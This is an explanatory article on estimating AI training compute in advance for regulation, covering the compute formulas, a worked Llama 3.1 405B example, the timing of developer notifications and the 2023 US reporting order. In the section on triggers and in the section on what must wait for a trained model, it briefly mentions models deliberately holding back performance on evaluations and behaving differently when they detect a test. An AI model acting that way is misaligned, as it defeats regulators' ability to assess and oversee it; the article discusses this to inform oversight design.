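# Measuring AI training compute in advance as a basis for early regulation

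## What training compute is and why it can be known before a model exists

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Researchers have long used it to compare the scale of AI systems, and since 2023 lawmakers have used it to decide which developers have special legal duties. For example, the European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The main advantage of such thresholds is that developers can estimate training compute in advance. A company has to secure the chips, data and money before it trains a very large model, and from these it can work out roughly how many operations the training will take. A law can therefore require the company to report a planned training run before there is a model to test.

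### How developers build a large model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure called the architecture. To train a model, developers feed it data and adjust the parameters a little at a time so that its predictions improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, divides the life of a model into development and deployment, but each contains several stages.

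Before training a large model, engineers choose its architecture, number of parameters and settings such as the learning rate, and they gather and clean enormous amounts of text, most of it from public sources. They also train miniature models to test which choices are worth using in the large one. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, an interview with a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, describes these experiments as a way to reduce uncertainty before the company commits its compute to a large run.

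In pre-training, the next phase, the model works through the data and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the usual length of a state-of-the-art training run at two to four months. The pre-trained model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant. Developers turn it into a product through post-training. They fine-tune it on smaller, chosen datasets and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub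 Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, describes the process as building a large computer, pre-training a model on it, and then using various techniques to draw out the model's latent abilities. He adds that progress in algorithms can blur the line between the phases.

Developers then test the model, use it internally and, in most cases, release it. The gap between training and release can be long. Anthropic published charts in December 2026 that included three internal models, dated August, September and November, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) noted that the company had released none of them. Developers use unreleased models for work in the meantime, including the development of their successors. Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026) reports that Anthropic is introducing a 14-day wait before a newly trained frontier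 model may help develop more advanced ones. A legal duty that begins only at release would not cover this period of internal use.

### Counting the operations

"Compute" can mean either computing hardware or the amount of calculation it performs. Training compute is an amount, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for fractions. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second and measures how fast a chip works. If training were a car journey, FLOP would be the distance and FLOP/s the speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Running at that speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. The distinction matters legally because the American executive order of 2023 set one reporting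 threshold for models in total operations and another for computing clusters in operations per second.

There are two standard ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data, counting a token again each time the model goes over it. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter that each token requires. The forward pass, which produces a prediction, takes about two, and the backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about four.

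Erben and colleagues qualify this formula. Many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters for any one token. For these models, N should count only the active parameters. The formula also leaves out some operations whose number grows with the length of the texts. This omission made little difference for Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model trained mostly on texts of moderate length. The formula gave a result about 6% below that of a fuller calculation.

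The other estimate starts from the hardware:

C = n × t × p × u

In this formula, n is the number of chips, t is the time they run in seconds, p is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and u is utilisation, the share of that peak the run achieves. Utilisation for language models is typically between 20% and 60%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish. Halving the number of bits used to store each number roughly doubles a chip's peak speed, so the estimate has to use the peak speed for the number format the developer will use.

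Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. By the model-based formula, training will take 6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10), or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The developer can then rearrange the hardware formula to work out how many chips to book and for how long. One A100 at 40% utilisation performs about 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so it would need about 11 days, and two would need about half that.

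The results do not match exactly in practice. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That difference is tolerable when thresholds are a factor of ten apart, but it could decide the legal status of a run planned close to a threshold.

### Why the inputs are planning decisions

A developer settles nearly every quantity in these formulas before training. The architecture determines the number of parameters, and the dataset and the planned number of passes through it determine the number of tokens. The developer has to buy or reserve the chips in advance, their datasheet lists their peak speed, and the length of the run is scheduled. The developer can only forecast utilisation, but can base the forecast on measurements from the small experiments.

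Large training runs are expensive enough that companies have their own reasons to estimate the compute accurately. Heim and Koessler calculated in 2024 that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for 10^26, at a rental price they called optimistic and without counting staff or experiments. At larger scales, chips are also scarce. Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of that year, so one such run would probably have used about half of them for three months, while the company also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments. A company has to decide deliberately to commit that many chips, and it also decides when the run starts. Qatar Day reported,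 for example, that Anthropic moved the pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027.

An advance figure is a forecast, because a company may stop a run early or extend it, and the estimate becomes more reliable only as the start approaches. It also assumes that the run has a beginning and an end. Erben and colleagues warn that developers may move towards continuous training, in which they keep updating one model and the compute accumulates with no obvious point at which they commit to using it.

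Proposals differ on which stages of training to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They point out that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute, that many different companies repeat it on the same base model, and that the research linking compute to performance concerns pre-training. The EU instead counts cumulative compute, which includes later stages. The argument from small size has since weakened. A year later, Erben and colleagues cited an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, and admitted that they would not have expected such a shift a year before. A figure for pre-training alone therefore covers less of the work than it once did, but a developer can plan and estimate large reinforcement-learning runs in the same way, because they also need chips and money.

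### Scaling laws

Training compute matters because of regularities known as scaling laws. Researchers train models of different sizes and measure each one's loss, meaning the error in its predictions, preferably on text it did not see in training. As parameters, data and compute grow together, loss falls along a smooth curve, which engineers can extend to estimate the loss of a model larger than any they have built. Models with lower loss have tended to be better at practical tasks such as answering exam questions or writing programs, so more compute has tended to mean more capability. But specific abilities can appear abruptly even when loss falls smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and then performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

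Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* replies that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, as with a self-driving car that either crashes or does not. On either view, a regulator who knows a model's loss in advance still does not know which abilities the model will have. Pachocki, who favours loss as a common yardstick, acknowledges this in OpenAI's post. On OpenAI's main test data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged once losses fell below 0.8. He writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those values.

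Compute is tied less closely to risk than to capabilities. Heim and Koessler write that compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. The harm a capable model might do also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and how well hospitals, banks and governments cope when something goes wrong. A count of operations contains no information about these factors, so it can give a statistical reason to look at a model but cannot measure the danger.

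### The argument for a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend basing law on training compute, despite its rough link to ability, by comparing it with the alternatives. It is a single quantity that a developer can calculate at little expense, whereas tests of ability are laborious and go out of date. It can be known before development. Outsiders can check it, because a compute provider (a company that rents out or runs data centres) can observe how many chips a customer used and for how long without seeing the model's design or training data. It also rises in proportion to cost, so a high threshold covers rich companies but not universities and start-ups. That last advantage shrinks as chips improve. They cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years, which brings a fixed threshold within reach of smaller firms.

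Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to reduce without losing capability. With a given architecture and training method, a developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold ends up with a worse model. By contrast, a company could make its model do badly on a particular test without reducing the underlying ability. But as training methods improve, developers can get the same ability from fewer operations. Heim and Koessler class this as natural progress rather than evasion. That is fair to the developers, but a model with dangerous abilities could still fall below the threshold and escape the regulator's notice.

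They conclude that a crude indicator should trigger light and provisional duties, while a precise one can justify burdensome and lasting duties. Passing a compute threshold should therefore lead to notification and to capability evaluations, which test what the model can do, including dangerous tasks. The results should determine which safeguards the developer must keep. Some precautions, such as protecting the model against theft, can apply from the start, so long as the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary. Regulation in other fields works this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant's concentration passes a set level before it carries out a full ecological risk assessment, and the EU singles out online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users for closer study of the risks they pose.

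The scheme handles false alarms better than missed dangers. A developer whose harmless model exceeds the threshold loses some time and money on reports and tests, but a dangerous model below the threshold gets no scrutiny unless a different rule requires it.

### When each possible trigger becomes known

Compute is appealing as a regulatory trigger in large part because the other triggers can only be used later. The table shows the earliest point at which a regulator could use each trigger, along with its ratings from what Heim and Koessler called a first-pass ranking.

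| Possible trigger | When it becomes known | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, and the cost that follows from it | Before training as an estimate, afterwards as a total | Medium | High |
| Loss | During training | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Capability evaluations | During or after training | Medium to high | Medium |
| Number of users | Mostly after release | High for some risks, low for others | High |
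| Actual harm | After it has happened | High | Low |
| Expert estimates of risk | At any stage | High | Low |

Expert estimates can be made before training and bear directly on what a regulator cares about, but they rest largely on judgement because there is so little history to draw on. Capability evaluations need a model that is at least partly trained. They can also miss abilities the model has, and a company, or conceivably a deceptive model, could hold back performance on purpose. User numbers are available only after release, which is too late for risks that arise earlier, such as theft of the model. Harm can be measured only after it has happened, which matters most when it is large and irreversible.

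However, Erben and colleagues observe that information from before training may be of limited use for assessing risk, because the trained model does not yet exist. An early trigger mostly gives a regulator time to prepare. If the regulator needs four weeks to set up its tests and find experts to run them, it has to hear about the model at least four weeks before the model is finished.

### Knowing the amount and predicting the ability

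The case for acting on compute in advance depends on two separate claims: that a developer can know the amount of training compute beforehand, and that this amount predicts what the model will be able to do. A developer can work out the amount through engineering and accounting, just as it can forecast the electricity bill for a run, and could do so even if compute had no bearing on ability. Predicting ability from compute relies on a historical pattern that has become less dependable.

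Large-scale reinforcement learning can raise a model's capability a good deal without changing its pre-training loss. Some of the clearest evidence comes from Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who compared the pre-training loss of successive models with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, and o3 had 0.902, yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than all three, at 0.876, but scored only 137. These comparisons test the relationship between loss and capability, and don't directly test compute. But they do count against any measure that covers only pre-training, including the version of training compute that Heim and Koessler recommend. Heim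 and Koessler had expected post-training to bring steady gains without letting a model overtake others pre-trained on far more compute.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, and that pre-training then began to improve again. Better pre-training does not necessarily require more compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

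A first filter can work with a loose correlation between compute and capability, as long as models above the threshold deserve testing more often than models below it and few of the most capable models fall below it. The second condition is becoming harder to meet. A measure closer to ability would sacrifice some warning time, because a regulator can measure loss only once training is under way and test abilities only once there is a model to test. Kaplan notes that loss can help forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but that forecast leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds later. Even companies with full access to their own records seem to consider the relation between compute and capability unresolved. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reported that Anthropic stated in September 2026 that a better understanding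 of how it produces models would improve the chances of relating compute to capability.

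## One training run from budget to finished model

Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released on 23 July 2024, can be used to check forecasts of both how much compute a training run will use and what the model will be able to do. Meta's Llama Team published most of the relevant figures in a technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), whereas the developers of later leading models have disclosed much less. The model is now mainly of historical interest. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page ranks it second of the 67 models Epoch tracked when it was released, but by mid-2026 it was 169th of 248.

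### The budget and the arithmetic

Meta's engineers worked from a pre-training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost 50 times what the company had spent on the largest Llama 2 model. They had to divide it between a larger model and more data, and they chose 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1 is a "dense" model, which uses every parameter for every token, so the model-based formula needs no adjustment:

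6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25, although the EU's duties for such models did not begin until August 2025.

The hardware provides a check. Meta used up to 16,384 H100 chips, and Nvidia gives the peak speed of an H100 as 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s in BF16, the 16-bit number format in which Meta measured its utilisation. With about 16,000 chips at 40% utilisation, the cluster performs:

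16,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 6.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s

That is about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day. At this rate the run takes roughly 70 days. It passes 10^25 FLOP at about day 18, when the model has trained on about 4.1 trillion tokens, a little over a quarter of its data.

The 40% utilisation and the constant number of chips are both simplifications. Meta reported utilisation of 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384, and 38% in a later stage with very long texts. Erben and colleagues point out that Meta's paper has no timeline, so outsiders do not know how long Meta used each arrangement. If Meta had stayed on 8,192 chips, the total would have crossed 10^25 at about day 33 instead of day 18.

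Meta's record of chip time allows another check. Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page, which reproduces Meta's description of the model family, gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model, or about 78 days on 16,384 chips. Interruptions probably account for much of the difference from 70 days, since Meta reported only that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. In one 54-day period, the training job stopped 466 times. Of these stops, 419 were unexpected, mostly because of confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Automated systems handled nearly all the stops, and only three required significant manual work. Midday heat also changed the chips' speed by 1–2%.

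Interruptions lengthen a run without adding much to the operations that count towards training, so they make the finishing date harder to predict than the total compute. They also make compute harder for outsiders to estimate. Utilisation averaged about 35% over all 30.84 million chip-hours. A regulator who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 40% would have estimated 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 16% above Meta's figure. That error would not have changed the model's legal status, because the run was far above the threshold.

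The same chip-hours would have cost about $56 million at the rental price Heim and Koessler assume, $1.80 an hour for an H100. Meta owned its chips, so it had committed the money well before the run. In March 2024, more than four months before the release, Meta (2024) publicly described two new clusters of 24,576 H100s each and a plan to own 350,000 H100s by the end of the year. It said it was already training Llama 3 on one of the clusters.

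### What the small runs predicted

Meta used small models to decide how to divide its compute budget between model size and training data. It chose several budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP and trained models of different sizes at each one, giving larger models less data to keep the compute the same. Across all budgets, the models ranged from 40 million to 16 billion parameters. A model too small for its budget learns less than it could, and one too large is trained on too little text, so the loss forms a U-shaped curve when plotted against size or data. The lowest point of the curve marks the best division of that budget.

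The engineers then fitted a formula to the lowest points:

D = A × C^α

Here D is the best number of training tokens for a compute budget C, and A and α are constants that the engineers estimated as 0.29 and 0.53. They extended the fitted curve to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and got a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what Meta eventually trained.

This was a long extrapolation, over which small errors grow. The largest small-scale budget was about 1/3,800 of the final one, or less than half an hour of work for the full cluster. Changing α by 0.01 changes the recommended number of tokens by about 80%, and the constants printed in the paper give about 10.5 trillion tokens rather than 16.55 trillion, probably because of rounding. Meta could tolerate some error because the U-shaped curves became flatter as the budget grew, so a slightly wrong division would reduce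 performance only slightly.

Meta also forecast a benchmark score. Loss does not translate directly into a score, so the engineers worked in two steps. They first used the small models to relate training compute to the probability that a model gives to the correct answers. Then they used the small models and the older, larger Llama 2 models to relate that probability to accuracy. With both relationships, they could predict a score from the planned compute before pre-training began.

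The paper illustrates the method with ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions written for schoolchildren. The forecast was slightly too low, and Meta called the method "quite accurate". This is good evidence that a developer can sometimes predict more than compute, but the test was favourable. Llama 3.1 405B scored 96.9% on ARC Challenge after post-training, and even the version with 8 billion parameters scored 83.4%, so scores were already close to the maximum. The method also needed earlier models that could already answer some of the questions, so it would be much less useful for a dangerous task at which every earlier model had failed completely.

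Small models can also mislead developers about what will improve a larger one. Meta added practice questions from two mathematics benchmarks towards the end of training. For the model with 8 billion parameters, scores rose by 24% on GSM8k, a set of school word problems, and by 6.4% on MATH, a harder set. For the model with 405 billion parameters, the gains were negligible.

Meta also changed the training data during the run. It increased the share of non-English text and mathematics, added more recent web pages, and reduced the share of data it had come to consider low quality. A detailed description of the data given to a regulator before training would have been partly wrong by the end. The compute estimate would still have been accurate, because it depends on the number of tokens, not their content.

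### Six points at which a developer knows more

Erben and colleagues study when a developer can reasonably be said to "know" that a model will pass a compute threshold, since the EU's legal deadline runs from that moment. They identify six knowledge points in a model's development. The timings are approximate, and they based much of their guidance on limited public data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies.

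| Knowledge point | Usual timing | What the developer knows | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Design concepts, approximate number of parameters, the most compute it could have available | Nearly all details of the run, including whether it will happen |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Architecture, rough number of parameters, amount of data, preliminary training plan | The compute estimate, which could still change substantially |
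| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Settings and architecture that small runs have confirmed | Some of the training method |
| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, committed chips, training pipeline | Actual utilisation and the effect of interruptions |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of speed and utilisation | Whether the developer will stop early or extend the run |
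| End of training | Usually 2–6 months after the start | Total compute for the run | How much post-training will add |

Meta planned its clusters as part of its infrastructure and estimated the model's size, 402 billion parameters, from its scaling experiments. By the time it committed thousands of chips to the run, it had nearly all the numbers for the two formulas.

Erben and colleagues prefer that developers notify the regulator at resource commitment. A developer that reports nine months ahead gives the regulator plenty of time, but the plan may change or be cancelled. One that reports after training has started can give a better estimate, but it is already using the compute, and the regulator can no longer influence how the run begins. At resource commitment, the developer has a reliable estimate and has not yet used most of the compute. The commitment also leaves evidence, such as a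 chip reservation, so a regulator could later check whether the notice came on time.

The developer could support its estimate with documents that already exist at that point. Erben and colleagues suggest that it report the number and type of chips for each training phase, the expected utilisation, the method behind the compute estimate, the shortest and longest likely duration, and a timeline with milestones. They cite the infrastructure and training sections of Meta's paper as an example of the technical detail needed. A notice would also need full information about the dataset, which those sections lack, and a forecast of hardware failures in place of Meta's measurements.

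The study is inconsistent about how much warning developers would give by notifying when they commit resources. Its table puts that commitment between a few days and two weeks before training. The executive summary says developers reach sufficient certainty one to three weeks before training, but recommends that they notify when they finalise the allocation of compute, "typically 3-4 weeks before training begins". According to the table, developers are usually still running scaling experiments three or four weeks before training.

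The discrepancy hardly matters for testing. A run like Meta's lasts ten or eleven weeks, so a regulator that needed four weeks to prepare its tests would have enough time even if it were notified on the first day. But protection against theft has to be in place when training starts. If the developer needs new security measures, a notice three days ahead is too late, while one four weeks ahead might be early enough.

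### What a regulator can do with the time

During infrastructure planning, a regulator can do little about an individual model, but it can estimate how many evaluators and how much equipment it will need. AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, has used scaling laws as one way to identify systems that are likely to match or surpass the state of the art and should therefore be tested, though it acknowledges that this method could miss some. Public data alone makes such planning difficult. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would pass 10^25 FLOP by various dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. Even provisional notices from developers would narrow such a range.

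Once the developer has settled on an architecture, the two sides can agree on access. They have to decide whether evaluators will use the model remotely or work inside the company, who may see confidential information, and whether evaluators can test a version without safeguards. These negotiations can take time, but they can happen before the model exists. A plan also shows what expertise the regulator needs. Meta planned for its model to handle documents of up to 128,000 tokens, work in several languages and use software tools, and each of these abilities requires different tests.

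Evaluators can begin preparing the tests at this stage. To test for a dangerous ability, they usually work out how a model might cause harm, design tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and then try to get the model to perform those tasks. Only the last step requires the model. For studies that measure how much a model helps people with a harmful task, evaluators can also recruit participants and measure how well they do without the model.

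#### Asking for predictions

After the scaling experiments, a regulator can ask the developer to predict how the finished model will perform on particular tests. The idea comes from Alan Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI. In Chan's example, a developer submits a trained model and some test results to a regulator, which then writes a wider set of tests on the same kind of task. The regulator describes these tests to the developer, who must predict whether the model will pass each one. If the developer is right only about half the time, which is no better than chance, it probably does not understand how its results carry over to new situations. The regulator could then require more testing or closer monitoring, or block the release.

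Erben and colleagues suggest using such predictions before full training begins. The developer would have to base them on small models or on an earlier large one, as Meta did for ARC Challenge. Chan, who proposed the original version, worries that a developer might secretly run the tests and present the results as predictions. That would be impossible before the model exists, but the developer could still adjust the model later to match its forecast, so the regulator might have to keep some of the questions secret.

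It is unclear whether developers could do this well. Chan accepts that people may be generally poor at predicting test results, even for existing models, in which case the exercise would reveal little about any one company. The scoring could also distort the predictions. Underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it, but a regulator that penalised only underestimates would encourage companies to exaggerate. Chan suggests also assessing the reasoning behind each prediction and comparing the developer's predictions with those of forecasters who know only basic facts such as training compute and model size. This comparison would be especially useful for an early notice because it would measure how much predictive information a developer's private experiments add to the compute figure.

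#### Securing the weights before they exist

Heim and Koessler would apply protection against theft from the start, and resource commitment is the last convenient moment to require it. The model's weights, the parameter values that training produces, need this protection from the first days of the run. Meta's system regularly saved the state of the model to storage so that the run could resume after one of its many interruptions. Each saved copy, or checkpoint, is a partly trained model that someone could steal. David Janků argues in the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* that a company might find a model too dangerous to release and still lose control of it through theft or by accident, citing the unintended release of Meta's original LLaMA model.

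Security would have less lasting value for a model like Llama 3.1, because Meta intended to publish the weights anyway. But it would preserve the regulator's chance to test the model before publication, after which nobody can recall the copies.

#### Testing partly trained versions

When training starts, the regulator can set dates for its plans. It could, for instance, test one checkpoint after the run has used a quarter of the planned compute and another after it has used half. For Meta's run, the first test would have fallen close to the day the total passed 10^25 FLOP.

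Meta's experience with Llama 3 shows that developers can get useful results this way. When Meta launched the smaller models in April 2024, it was still training the largest one, but it shared preliminary benchmark scores from a recent checkpoint. According to The Decoder's *Meta's new open-source Llama 3 beats Google's Gemini 1.5*, those scores suggested that the largest model could reach the level of GPT-4. An evaluator with access to the same checkpoint could have started work then, three months before the model's release.

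Evaluators would have to treat such scores as provisional. A checkpoint has seen only part of the data and has usually had no post-training, so it may fail at tasks that the finished model will do easily. A low score is therefore only weak evidence that the finished model will be safe, but a checkpoint that already has a dangerous ability gives the regulator reason to act at once. Checkpoints also let the regulator compare the developer's predictions with real measurements while there is still time to change the later tests.

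When training ends, the developer can replace its estimate with the actual total. Erben and colleagues recommend a more detailed report then and another once the model is final. By that point the regulator should have its staff, access and tests ready.

#### What has to wait for the model

Until a model exists, evaluators cannot look for abilities that nobody predicted, try to break the safeguards, or find out whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test. A developer that wanted to show in advance that its model was harmless could compare the design with those of existing models, as Erben and colleagues suggest. The comparison would be a weak argument if the new run used much more compute than the earlier ones.

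Janků doubts that testing before release is enough and wants governments to require guarantees of safety before development. But nobody has a method for proving that an untrained model will be safe, so strictly requiring such proof could amount to banning large runs. A regulator that relies on early notice can require security measures and prepare its tests, but it has to leave most decisions about release until it has the test results.

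### Runs with no clear start

Measuring compute in advance assumes that training has a recognisable beginning. Llama 3.1 405B's training had one, although it consisted of several stages. After the initial pre-training, Meta used about 800 billion tokens to extend the length of text the model could handle, and then gradually reduced the learning rate to zero. Six rounds of post-training followed, each using new human judgements and examples generated by the latest versions of the model. Pre-training alone used far more than 10^25 FLOP, so a regulator could have ignored the later stages and still known that the model was above the threshold.

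With continuous training, a developer may never approve a single large run. Suppose it assigns 4,000 H100s permanently to one model, at 40% utilisation. The total grows by about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP a day and passes a threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 73 days. Erben and colleagues propose that the developer notify when it commits to a training programme that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period. If that period were 60 days and the law required only one projection, at the outset, this developer would have nothing to report. If it also had to keep the projection up to date, it would have to notify at about day 13, 60 days before it passed the threshold.

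Continuous training also makes test results go out of date. Janků notes that current evaluations assume that training ends before deployment, whereas a model that keeps learning could change so much that the original results no longer describe it. A regulator would need both the original notice and a schedule of repeated tests, perhaps one for each further increase in compute.

Large-scale post-training creates a different difficulty because it shortens the time between the decision and the result. The developer starts from an existing model, so it need not design an architecture and may need fewer scaling experiments. Several knowledge points that were weeks apart for Llama 3.1 could fall within a few days. A developer might also continue reinforcement learning for as long as the results improve, so the decision that pushes total compute over the threshold could come partway through training.

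Training may even involve two companies. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another gives it 3 × 10^24 FLOP of further training. Neither amount reaches the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but together they come to 1.1 × 10^25. On a cluster like Meta's, the second company could finish its part in less than a week. Erben and colleagues would require notification as soon as it is reasonably certain that the combined total will pass the threshold. To apply that rule, the second company has to know how much compute the first one used, and few developers publish that figure.

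## The US reporting order of 2023 to 2025

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order covered many uses of AI, and section 4.2 required companies developing the largest models to tell the government about training runs they were still planning. The requirement lasted less than fifteen months because President Donald Trump revoked the order on the day he took office in January 2025.

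### What companies had to report

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose the reporting duties on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a potential dual-use foundation model. The order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

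These companies had to report any ongoing or planned training and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how they secured the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. Until the government issued guidance on these tests, companies had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

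The order also set interim conditions based on training compute, covering any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23. Both integer and floating-point operations counted, so a developer could not avoid the thresholds by training with integer arithmetic.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The interim condition was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data centre with networking of over 100 gigabits per second. (The order separately told the Commerce Department to propose reports and identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies.)

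### Why the cluster rule gave earlier warning

The reporting duty covered planned training, but the interim condition for models applied to any model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. On a literal reading, a company might not meet that condition until the run had used that much compute. The cluster condition could apply before training began, because it depended on hardware that a company needs in order to start a run.

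At 40% utilisation, a cluster at the threshold performs:

10^20 × 0.40 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The cluster therefore needs 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to perform 10^26 operations. The owner had to report the cluster when acquiring it, if not earlier during development, so the government would learn of it before anyone could use it for a run of that size. The government would not learn from the notice what the owner planned to train, or whether the owner would use the chips to serve customers instead.

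A cluster of this size needs about 101,000 H100 chips if the owner counts their peak speed in the 16-bit format that Meta used for Llama 3.1. It needs about half as many if the owner counts 8-bit operations, and about a quarter as many if the owner also counts sparsity, a feature that raises a chip's advertised speed by skipping some of the zeros in a calculation. The order did not settle which figure to use. Meta's clusters of 24,576 H100s would have fallen just short even counting 8-bit operations with sparsity, and Llama 3.1 405B was well below the model threshold.

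The cluster rule could also miss large training runs. A developer could reach 10^26 operations in 90 days with about 32,500 H100s, roughly a third of the cluster threshold in 16-bit operations. The rule gave no useful warning for biological models, since about 100 H100s can perform 10^23 operations in 29 days. Only the duty to report planned training could give the government advance notice of these runs.

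### What the government collected

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, first used a mandatory survey. It sent the questions on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models, and later called the survey a pilot. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the survey as requiring companies to tell the department "every time they train a new large language model", according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and other tech giants will have to warn US government*.

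In October 2024, the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* reported that companies had disclosed their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and the large clusters they possessed. This is the best evidence that the reporting system worked in practice, but it is limited. The statement doesn't name the companies, give any dates or the number of planned runs, or compare any forecast with the compute a company eventually used. The law generally prohibits publishing the companies' answers.

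The survey evidently asked for much more than a compute figure, judging by complaints from SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies. SIIA asked BIS to update the benchmarks on which companies reported scores, to put less emphasis on whether a company would "pause" development or deployment, and to ask questions that better reflected the limited role of outside evaluators in release decisions.

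### The proposed rule of September 2024

A survey depends on the government knowing whom to ask. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024) explains that under the existing regulations, nobody had to respond until BIS issued a survey. BIS's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024, proposed to make reporting automatic and to change several of the conditions in the order.

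| | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | A run of more than 10^26 operations, under way or planned within six months |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | To be covered by a separate survey |
| Clusters | 10^20 operations per second, networking over 100 Gbit/s, in one data centre | More than 10^20 operations per second without sparsity, networking over 300 Gbit/s, no single-site condition |
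| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter |

Companies would notify BIS by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October each year, listing activities planned for the following six months. BIS would then send questions on the subjects in the order, and could add others. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer, and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop filing.

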